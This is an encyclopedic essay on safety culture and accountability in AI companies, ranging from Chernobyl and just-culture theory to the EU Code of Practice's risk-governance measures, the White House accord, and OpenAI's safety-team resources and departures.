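# Safety culture and personal accountability inside AI companies

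## What safety culture and accountability mean

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organization's everyday decisions. The term began in the nuclear industry and later spread to aviation, railways and hospitals. Several companies that build advanced AI have now published a frontier safety policy, which sets rules for testing their most capable models and for what the company must do when a model becomes dangerous. Such a policy does little unless staff still run the tests when a launch date is close and someone has to explain any failure to run them.

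Accountability is a person's duty to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It is in tension with safety culture because employees who expect punishment for every mistake will hide their mistakes. But if a company never punishes anyone, following its rules is optional.

### Chernobyl and the first definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The panel did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which described it as the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. The IAEA later widened the wording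 beyond nuclear plants to "protection and safety", as the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows. Bank supervisors use a related term, risk culture, for how staff take, discuss and challenge risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI also uses that term and lists signs of a healthy risk culture.

The panel wanted the definition to cover structure as well as attitude. Managers build a framework of written responsibilities without gaps or overlaps, an internal unit that scrutinizes the work and reports to senior management, and incentives that do not rest on output alone. Staff respond with less concrete habits, such as asking before a task what could go wrong and what to do if it does. The panel expected everyone who read such a list to say they already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes-or-no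 checklist.

The panel's second look at Chernobyl shows what the idea of safety culture is for. In 1986 the panel had given much weight to the Soviet account, which blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) withdrew part of that judgment. For instance, Soviet experts had claimed that the operators broke a ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such ban existed at the time. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system, but with the chief engineer's approval. The reactor's control rods also had a design fault. Under some conditions, inserting them to shut the reactor down would at first speed up the reaction. Engineers had discovered this at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organization told the other plants that it would limit how far operators could pull the rods out, but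 it never did and apparently forgot about it.

The panel concluded that safety culture was deficient throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, operated and regulated reactors, not just at the one plant. It also criticized the operators, in some of its harshest language, for changing the test procedure on the spot when they knew the reactor was in a very different state from the one the test called for. An inquiry that stopped at the operators would have left the design of the rods unchanged. Both findings can be true, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to act on both.

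### The parts of a safety culture

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, divided safety culture into parts that an outsider can look for. In a reporting culture, people report their errors and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). For example, an engineer reports that she ran an evaluation with the wrong settings, even though nobody else would have noticed. In a just culture, she can do so without fear for her job, while a colleague who fakes a result cannot count on the same protection. In a flexible culture, authority moves to whoever knows most in an emergency, so the engineer on call at night can switch off a misbehaving model without first getting a vice-president's approval. In a learning culture, the company makes changes after an error, such as having the evaluation software reject those settings. When all four work, the organization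 has what Reason called an informed culture, in which the people who run it know where its dangers are.

The parts of a safety culture depend on one another. Without trust, people don't file reports, and the organization then has nothing to learn from. Reason (1997) also relays organizational theorists' descriptions of cultures that have gone wrong. In one, which psychologists call learned helplessness, people give up trying because they have so often found that their efforts change nothing. In another, people keep repeating a practice because it eases their shared anxiety, whether or not it reduces the danger. A safety review could deteriorate in either way while its records still looked fine.

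On this view, culture should matter most for the largest accidents, and isn't needed to explain why a worker slips on a stair. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, and a disaster requires a gap in every layer at the same time. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) argued that culture is uniquely suited to making these gaps line up, because it reaches every part of an organization.

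A separate line of research started from organizations that run dangerous technology for long periods with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Scholars call them high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study management, credit them with five habits, and people who want AI companies run like nuclear plants usually have something like these in mind:

- Preoccupation with failure. A carrier's crew walks the flight deck looking for loose bolts before the aircraft fly.
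- Reluctance to simplify. After a bad landing, investigators do not settle for "pilot error" and ask about fatigue, lighting and signals as well.
- Sensitivity to operations. Senior officers watch launches as they happen and do not wait for a weekly summary.
- Commitment to resilience. The crew rehearses for a deck fire, on the assumption that there will be one.
- Deference to expertise. A junior sailor who sees an obstruction on the deck can stop a landing.

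### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability has four parts: someone answers, to someone else, for something in particular, with some possible consequence. This definition draws heavily on the work of Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who described accountability as a relation between a person and a forum that can question and judge them. When a policy provides less accountability than it suggests, the most common reason is that one of the four parts is missing. "The head of testing answers to the board's safety committee for whether each required test took place before release, and the committee can remove her" includes all four. "Safety is everyone's responsibility" doesn't specify who asks the questions or what happens after a bad answer.

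Responsibility is the duty to do the work, and managers assign it beforehand. The IAEA's panel wanted managers to document it in enough detail to prevent ambiguity. A person can hold a responsibility for years without any real accountability, because nobody asks how the work went. Legal liability requires a law and usually a court or regulator, but a company can be liable even if all its employees behaved reasonably. Blame is a judgement that someone deserves reproach. It requires no procedure, and people often blame someone before anyone has asked for an explanation.

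Accountability, legal liability and blame don't always fall on the same person. In 2018, an Uber car under automated control struck and killed a person, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim, and that people who monitor automation without actively controlling it tend to lose track of what is going on. The paper calls the driver a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The driver faced legal liability and plenty of blame, but neither settles who at the company should have answered for the decision to rely on a bored driver as the backstop.

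### Just culture and the test for culpability

Just culture is a practice in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment, while managers still punish reckless or deliberate breaches. In 1991 the IAEA's panel wanted managers to treat errors mainly as experience to learn from, to discipline people for gross negligence or repeated deficiency, and never to punish staff in a way that led them to hide errors. The panel called this a delicate balance but did not explain how to strike it. Reason's later theory, which is the best known, added a procedure for doing so.

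An investigator asks, in order, whether the person intended the act and the harm, whether they knew the rule and could in practice have followed it, and whether a colleague with similar training in the same position would have done the same. Transport bodies have turned these questions into flowcharts. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), written for Britain's railways, has investigators rule out deliberate harm first, then check whether staff followed the procedure and whether it was practicable to do so, then compare the person with a peer. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, lists conduct in decreasing order of culpability, from intentional damage to unintentional mistake, and investigators also check whether the person has been in similar situations before. Vietnam Airlines tells its investigators not to presume guilt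 from such a history, since it may only mean that the person needs more training.

People often break a rule intentionally without wanting anything bad to happen. In a later chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason traced his interest in this to Chernobyl, whose operators deliberately departed from procedure in the last half hour to finish their test. He separated errors, where the person does not mean to deviate, from violations, where they do. After identifying a violation, investigators still need to ask why the person broke the rule. Mascini (2005) studied a coke factory where operators regularly broke rules even though wrong decisions could have very serious consequences. He analysed the reasons they gave to find out whether the violations could automatically be called human error.

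Suppose a company's policy requires testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks before anyone outside the research team may use it. An engineer releases an updated model to 300 colleagues without the test. A week later, someone runs the test and finds that the model is harmless. These facts fit three different stories.

Perhaps the release form lists the test under "new models", and the engineer thought hers was a revision of an old one, so she did not know she was skipping anything. The investigator shows the form to four of the engineer's colleagues, and three read it the same way. She faces no discipline, and whoever is responsible for the form has to rewrite it.

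Or perhaps she knew the rule. The test needed two days on machines that other teams had booked for the next two weeks, her manager had fixed the release for Friday, and the team had skipped the test on its last three releases with his knowledge. She broke the rule knowingly, but it was not workable, and colleagues in her position had done the same. She should still explain why she didn't raise the problem, and might get some coaching about it. The manager and whoever decides how many machines are available for the test should face harder questions.

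In the last story, the machines were available and a colleague had reminded her about the test that morning. She wanted her model out before another team's, so she skipped the test and ticked the box to confirm she had run it. She acted deliberately, she knew the rule and could have followed it, and her colleagues would not have done the same. The company disciplined her even though the model was harmless.

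The engineer is accountable in all of these stories because in each she has to explain herself to someone who can act on her answer. She is to blame only where she falsified the form. Blame doesn't depend on the outcome, so if misreading the form had led to a serious break-in, she would still not deserve punishment. This standard is hard to keep to after a real disaster, when the press is paying attention.

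Just culture differs from a "no blame" policy, though people often confuse the two. Under a just culture, culpable acts still have consequences. Reason reported early indications from aviation organizations that only around a tenth of the actions contributing to bad events counted as culpable. If that is roughly right, staff can report the great majority of unsafe acts without fear of punishment.

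The investigator is the weak point of a just-culture procedure. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that operator error is a product of the environment in which people work, and that investigators are prone to hindsight bias, dwelling on what the operator did wrong and overlooking what made sense at the time. Colleagues who judge whether they would have done the same usually know the outcome too. The investigator also normally works for the managers who set the deadline, and if those managers run the whole procedure, they can easily leave out their own part in the error.

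### Does culture predict accidents?

The evidence for safety culture is thinner than its popularity suggests. Researchers mostly measure safety climate, which is how seriously employees say on questionnaires that their workplace takes safety. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found that climate correlated with whether workers followed safety rules and volunteered for safety activities, but the further link to accidents was weak. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies by whether they measured climate or injuries first. It found that injuries predicted later climate scores better than climate scores predicted later injuries, so part of the association comes from people thinking less of their managers after somebody gets hurt. Management's perceived commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the topics the questionnaires cover.

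The correlations with injuries in this literature run at very roughly −0.2 to −0.3, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in injuries that safety climate accounts for, about 4 to 9 per cent. The relationship is real, but far too weak to certify a company as safe on the basis of a good staff survey.

A bigger limit is that the studies count injuries to workers, whereas Reason's argument was about disasters. British studies of sites with major hazards found no significant correlation between the rate of injuries that led to lost working time and the rate at which dangerous substances escaped. In a study of more than 700 such escapes in the 1990s, 110 came from maintenance. Staff had failed to follow a planned procedure in 17 of those, and the organization had not provided an adequate procedure in the other 93. The most important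 claim for AI companies is that culture helps to prevent rare and very large failures. This is plausible and accident inquiries support it, but correlations with worker injuries do not test it. AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of the injury rate to compare with their staff surveys.

### The objection that nobody can install a culture

Even if culture matters, advice to change it might be useless. Kroll and colleagues take up the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. They argue that culture grows out of an organization's history, hierarchy and incentives, and that it makes some actions thinkable and legitimate but doesn't by itself make them happen. A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the airline is already committed to taking a short-term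 loss to avoid a catastrophe.

Most of their examples are good practices that continued in form but lost their effect. Experiments on teams have found that an appointed devil's advocate has limited effect when the others can tell that the dissent is a formality. Documentation can also become a ritual. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. They were allowed to object, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their objections from stopping the launch.

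Kroll and colleagues mostly want organizations to give critics power and to make commitments in advance. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision. The organization should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to reargue this under a deadline. It should keep records that let an investigator trace who made a decision and why. Teams should rehearse failures, for instance by imagining before a launch that the project has already gone wrong and listing the reasons. Outside the organization, they want regulation that penalizes ignoring known hazards, and protected reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

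Software companies already have a working example in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its central tool is an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service may have over a period. Once a team has used up the budget, the accepted course is to delay new features. Executives can usually override this, but the process is deliberately onerous and includes a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues credit the success of error budgets to leaders who committed themselves in advance and had a business reason to do so, since outages lose money and damage a company's reputation. They don't expect leaders to make such commitments where safety runs against a firm's interests in both the short and the long term, and they argue that in those cases the commitment has to come from outside.

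This position is closer to Reason's than the slogan suggests. Reason wrote of "engineering a just culture", and a board could vote for nearly everything that Kroll and colleagues recommend, including a protected channel, a critic with standing, and a threshold fixed ahead of time. But a company can put those conditions in place and still not get the habits. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that little research has tested whether practices such as standardized documentation improve safety. They dismiss worries about catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, which are a large part of why frontier safety policies exist. Their argument about organizations doesn't depend on that view, and someone who takes those worries seriously has, if anything, more reason to care whether an engineer's objection can stop a launch.

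## The EU Code of Practice: who must own, check and challenge risk

The European Union has tried to impose some of these conditions on AI companies from outside. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society that are specific to the most capable models. The Act is vague about how developers should do this. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies the detail. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

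Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way. They have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. But the Code includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Most of the chapter's ten commitments deal with testing models, securing them and reporting incidents, but Commitment 8 deals with the organization. It covers who is responsible for risk (Measure 8.1), what resources those people get (Measure 8.2) and risk culture (Measure 8.3).

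### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk into four parts. Ownership means managing the risks, including the response when something goes wrong. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and watching whether they do their job. Assurance means having people who don't run the work check that the controls are adequate and report the results to the board. Oversight means supervising the whole process. Banks have long used a similar division, in which a trading desk owns its risks, a separate risk department monitors them, internal auditors check both, and the board oversees everyone.

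Companies have to spread these responsibilities across up to five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or another suitable independent body), the executives, the operational teams, and internal and external auditors where the company has them. The distribution only has to suit the company's structure. That is loose enough to leave a company unsure whether it has complied, so the drafters added an arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient:

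- A specific committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees the process.
- Executives who run the risky business, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks. They hand narrower responsibilities down to the managers of particular research areas or products.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk.
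- Someone like a head of internal audit provides assurance, with an audit staff and, "as appropriate", auditors from outside.

The head of research owns the risks because she can change what the company builds, even though she has the most to gain from pressing ahead. If the chief risk officer owned them, she could treat them as his problem.

The rule that the monitor must not run research or product is part of this arrangement, which is presumed sufficient, but not part of the basic duty. A company that let its head of research monitor himself would lose the presumption and have to persuade the regulator that its arrangement was just as good. Smaller companies get easier terms. For example, one board member can do the overseeing, and the board's periodic review can replace an audit department.

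### A launch decision in a lab of 500

Suppose a lab with 500 staff has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Firms of this size can qualify for easier terms, but this lab's revenue and assets are too large. Three directors form the board's risk committee. The head of research and the head of product own the model's risks, and a manager under the head of product is responsible for the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model to break into computer systems. A chief risk officer with a staff of twelve assesses the risks. A head of internal audit reports to the risk committee.

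Ten days before launch, the risk officer's team gets around the safeguards in an afternoon. The head of product thinks few customers would bother to try, and a competitor is about to release something similar.

If the lab had not separated the roles, she would have written the risk assessment of her own work and might have described the finding as a minor limitation. Instead, she can argue with the risk officer's report but can't edit it or move him to another project. The auditor can check whether the lab ran the tests it promised in its policy, and takes the findings to the directors without going through the people who want to launch.

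But the risk officer's job is to support and monitor, and Commitment 8 gives him no power to veto the launch. Elsewhere in the chapter, companies commit to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves. CSET sees some protection in requiring companies to set those criteria beforehand, so that they can't relax them when a launch is close. A company can still revise its framework, though it must record how and why.

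Several conflicts of interest remain. The chief executive, who also wants the launch, appoints both the risk officer and the head of product and sets their pay. All three probably own shares that a successful launch would make more valuable. The directors may be investors, because the drafters accepted an ordinary board committee and set no independence test for its members. The company also chooses and pays any outside auditor. Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" party as one with no financial dependence on the company, but the rule on assurance doesn't use that term.

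The risk officer may also lack the resources to do his job. Suppose he wants to test a repair to the safeguards, which takes three days on computers that the head of research has booked for training. Measure 8.2 addresses this by requiring the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power to the people with risk responsibilities. Access and computing power matter most here, since even a risk officer with a large budget is helpless if he can't see the test results or run the model. The Code requires resources to be appropriate to the risks but sets no minimum amounts. If the two executives disagree about the computers, the chief executive will most likely decide.

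### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Under Measure 8.3, companies must promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate steps so that the people with these responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The drafters gave seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss decisions about systemic risk openly and challenge them.
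3. The people who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge it without bias and to discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
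7. The company does not retaliate against people who disclose information about systemic risks to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

The seventh indicator defines retaliation broadly, to include bad appraisals and a hostile working environment as well as dismissal. It covers an engineer who goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, but not one who tells the head of product in a meeting that the safeguards don't work. That engineer has to rely on the vaguer second and fifth indicators. Her case is probably more common, and the company needs to hear from her earlier.

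Bank regulators had addressed many of the same issues a decade earlier. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published guidance to help supervisors assess risk culture in banks. The guidance grouped the signs of a sound culture under four headings: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The Code's first three indicators closely match three of these headings.

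Accountability is the only heading in the bank guidance without a match in the Code. In the guidance it included clear consequences, so someone who breached a risk limit could expect this to affect their pay, their career and perhaps their job. It also covered the reporting of concerns, on which the Code has more detail. Under Commitment 8, the lab's head of product has defined responsibilities and a board committee that can question her. But the commitment sets no consequences for her if she ignores the risk officer and the safeguards fail, and this is the only one of the four parts of accountability that the drafters left to the company.

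Another difference is that bank supervisors were supposed to use the guidance in discussions with directors and managers and form their own view of the bank over time, whereas AI companies gather the evidence of their culture themselves. The AI Office receives the companies' frameworks, which have to describe how they allocate responsibility for risk, and can ask for records of key decisions.

### How to pass without changing

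In the Code, the word "including" introduces a required minimum, according to the glossary, so companies can't omit any of the four responsibilities or the four kinds of resources. The seven indicators are only "examples", joined by "and/or", so a company could leave out any that reflect badly on it. For example, the chief executive of the invented lab could claim two of the seven by presenting the safety framework at a staff meeting and emailing everyone the whistleblower policy the same afternoon.

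The survey is easy to manage, though it looks more demanding. Say that 450 of the lab's 500 staff report being comfortable raising concerns, a score of 90 per cent. Thirty of the 500 test models or assess their risks, and only 12 of those 30 are comfortable. Most of the people whose objections matter most are therefore uncomfortable raising them, which can't be seen from the overall score. Now suppose ten of the worried testers resign and the lab doesn't replace them. The lab is now worse at catching dangerous models, but its overall score rises to 92 per cent and the score among its testers rises from 40 per cent to 60.

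This can happen without anyone cheating, but managers who want a better score can also run the survey just after the annual bonus, or break the results down by teams so small that nobody believes the answers are anonymous. Counting reports has a similar problem, since few reports might mean that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the reporting channel. Even an honest survey is a poor guide to the risk of disasters, given how weakly staff surveys predict ordinary injuries.

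There is still a good case for leaving the indicators flexible. A developer with 40 staff can't run a survey that is both anonymous and informative, and might learn more from an outsider who interviews everyone who leaves. Samwald and colleagues wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, and companies to be allowed other methods if the results are at least as good. Companies would also be tempted to optimize for fixed indicators. The nuclear experts who first defined safety culture warned against using their questions as a checklist, and the Financial Stability Board gave supervisors a similar warning. Nobody has shown which of the seven indicators, if any, predicts safer decisions at an AI company, so making all of them compulsory now could entrench the wrong ones.

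A company that wants to do the minimum can't rely entirely on the Code's flexibility. Under the Code, signatories should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A regulator could therefore decide that a staff meeting and an email don't amount to a healthy culture.

The best compromise is probably to let companies choose their indicators but have the AI Office ask for evidence that is harder to manipulate. For the survey, the Office could ask for the response rate, the results for people who work on risk, and how many of those people have left. A list of launches the risk officer objected to, with what the company did each time, would be even more useful. The Code already gives the Office a way to ask for this, because companies must keep track of their key decisions on risk. Whatever its survey score, a lab would need to explain why its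 risk officer had never objected, or had objected often without changing anything.

### What companies had written down, and who signed

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight companies' published policies with the Code. It found no safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The other five companies' policies varied widely.

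| Company | Who decides on a release | Who oversees the decision | Audits in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a responsible officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Security; outside review of procedures about once a year |
| OpenAI | Its leadership, after advice from an internal safety group | A board committee that can reverse the decision | Security, by outside auditors |
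| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response to a dangerous capability | One of the same councils periodically reviews how the policy is working | Only as an example of a possible safeguard |
| Meta | A leadership team, with no members named | Nobody beyond that team | None |
| xAI | Not defined | Nobody | None |

The comparison describes policies without scoring them, and some of it is out of date because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and part of the Google DeepMind entry came from an older version. A company as large as Google may also have auditors and reporting channels that its AI policy doesn't mention. Even so, assurance was clearly the least developed of the four responsibilities. The audits in the policies mostly concerned security, such as whether someone could steal the model, rather than how well the company judged the model's dangers. On culture, the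 Future of Life Institute found internal channels for concerns in the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, but none in those of Google DeepMind and Meta.

xAI is the strangest case. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page that includes the list of signatories, shows that xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and neither of the other two, on transparency and copyright. So the only part of the Code it accepted was the part that contains Commitment 8. Yet its policy of August 2025 named risk owners and nobody to monitor, audit or oversee them.

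In September 2026 the same list had 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, Nvidia and the three Chinese companies were absent. Commitment 8 doesn't apply to everyone who signed, because its chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

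The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A month after these powers began, the European Commission page listed no enforcement decisions, though it is very early to judge. The page described a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. The drafters were worried about capacity in 2025, when they called for a safety unit of 100 people within an AI Office team of 200.

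A breach of Commitment 8 would be hard to see from outside. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, companies have to review whether they have followed their frameworks and note any lapses and the reasons for them. But they publish summaries of their frameworks only when necessary to deal with systemic risk, a limit that CSET criticized for reducing public scrutiny. If the lab's chief executive cut the risk officer's staff from twelve to three, the public would most likely hear about it from an employee.

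### The White House accord

The United States has taken a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it has four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. On paper, these correspond roughly to ownership, monitoring, assurance and oversight in the Code.

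The accord is firmer than the Code in two respects. Its signatories all promised to have an external auditor, whereas the Code calls for outside assurance only as "appropriate". They also promised that the board committee would be independent. The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, which had stayed out of the Code.

The accord is much weaker on how companies manage risk internally. The signatories agreed to "empower an internal team", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but none of the four points prevents that team from working for the head of research. The points also don't cover computing power for the checkers, open challenge or retaliation. The risk officer in the invented lab could lose his independence without anyone breaching the accord, although an outside auditor might notice.

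No regulator enforces the accord either. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The accord also creates no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company can choose its own auditor and, at least at first, its own tests. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

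The companies agreed to deadlines for their promises when they met administration officials on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account that they would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the end of January to review compliance.

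Four weeks is not long to find an auditor in this field. Irwin (2026) reported in November, in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, that too few people had the skills to staff a strong system of independent auditing, and that training more could take longer than many realize. With six companies hiring auditors at once, some of the auditors may well come from the companies they will audit.

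## OpenAI's safety teams: hiring, resources and departures

Few people can judge how dangerous an advanced AI model is, and AI companies compete to hire them. A company must also give them computing power, access and some influence, or they will leave. OpenAI's record on this from 2023 to 2026 is unusually well documented, largely because many of those who left have said why.

### The promise of computing power

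In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is research on making AI do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. "Compute" here means time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

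Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) drew on about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team could ask for extra chips in between, but these sources said leadership routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

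Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. Nobody disputed that the team was short of chips, but the sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. One said the shortage had existed from the start.

It's less clear that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or one or two units a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year. If the team had received 4 units in its ten months, OpenAI would have been far behind at 20 units a year but almost on schedule at 5. If most of the computing power was due in the final year, nobody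 can show a breach before July 2027. The promise also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so once the company had 1,000 units, the promised 20 would be only 2 per cent of its total.

OpenAI later described the purpose of the promise more broadly. In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to ask whether the company would honour its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that it would, over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). Altman then posted that the 20 per cent was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV, 2024).

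Altman had a point, since the 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for work on controlling superintelligent systems, and had described its safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If the product work counts too, the company could reach 20 per cent without devoting any computing power to controlling superintelligence.

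OpenAI was barely accountable for keeping its promise. It made no executive responsible for the promise, set no yearly amount and gave nobody outside the company a right to see the figures. The shortfall became public only because people who feared losing their jobs or their shares talked to a reporter.

### Why Leike left

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. In the same series of posts, he said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

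Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work. They wanted to rely much more on testing the models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. That view is defensible and could justify giving Superalignment fewer chips, but if OpenAI did so for that reason, it should have revised its public promise.

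Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing at the company to win arguments about computing power. That would have made the team's resources depend on his relationships with colleagues, which broke down in November 2023. A fixed quarterly allocation that executives could cut only by giving the board written reasons would have been much more secure.

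### Changes of leadership, 2024 to 2026

Two other parts of OpenAI do most of the work that would count as assessing and reducing risk under the EU Code. The first is Preparedness, a team OpenAI set up in 2023 to evaluate catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it until mid-2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

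A later head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on a health-care team. He said he had become disconnected from hands-on work after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness, and Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). Early in 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

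The other part is safety systems, which Johannes Heidecke led for two years. In July 2026 he told staff he was leaving, after a reorganization that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. She became vice-president of research and safety, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* noted was a new role. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo seen by WIRED, writing that the demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles.

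OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. In August the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year.

Merging safety with research may be reasonable, because safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model can learn about a new design early, when it is still easy to change. When OpenAI did this with its Superalignment team in 2024, Holmes defended the idea in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

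This argument applies much better to research than to checking models. Superalignment was trying to invent methods, and that work benefits from being close to the models. People who check a finished model need distance from its builders, but Glaese's title covers both research and safety. OpenAI could still match the arrangement the EU Code presumes is sufficient if someone else, perhaps the head of preparedness, does the monitoring and is independent of her.

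### What the departures mean

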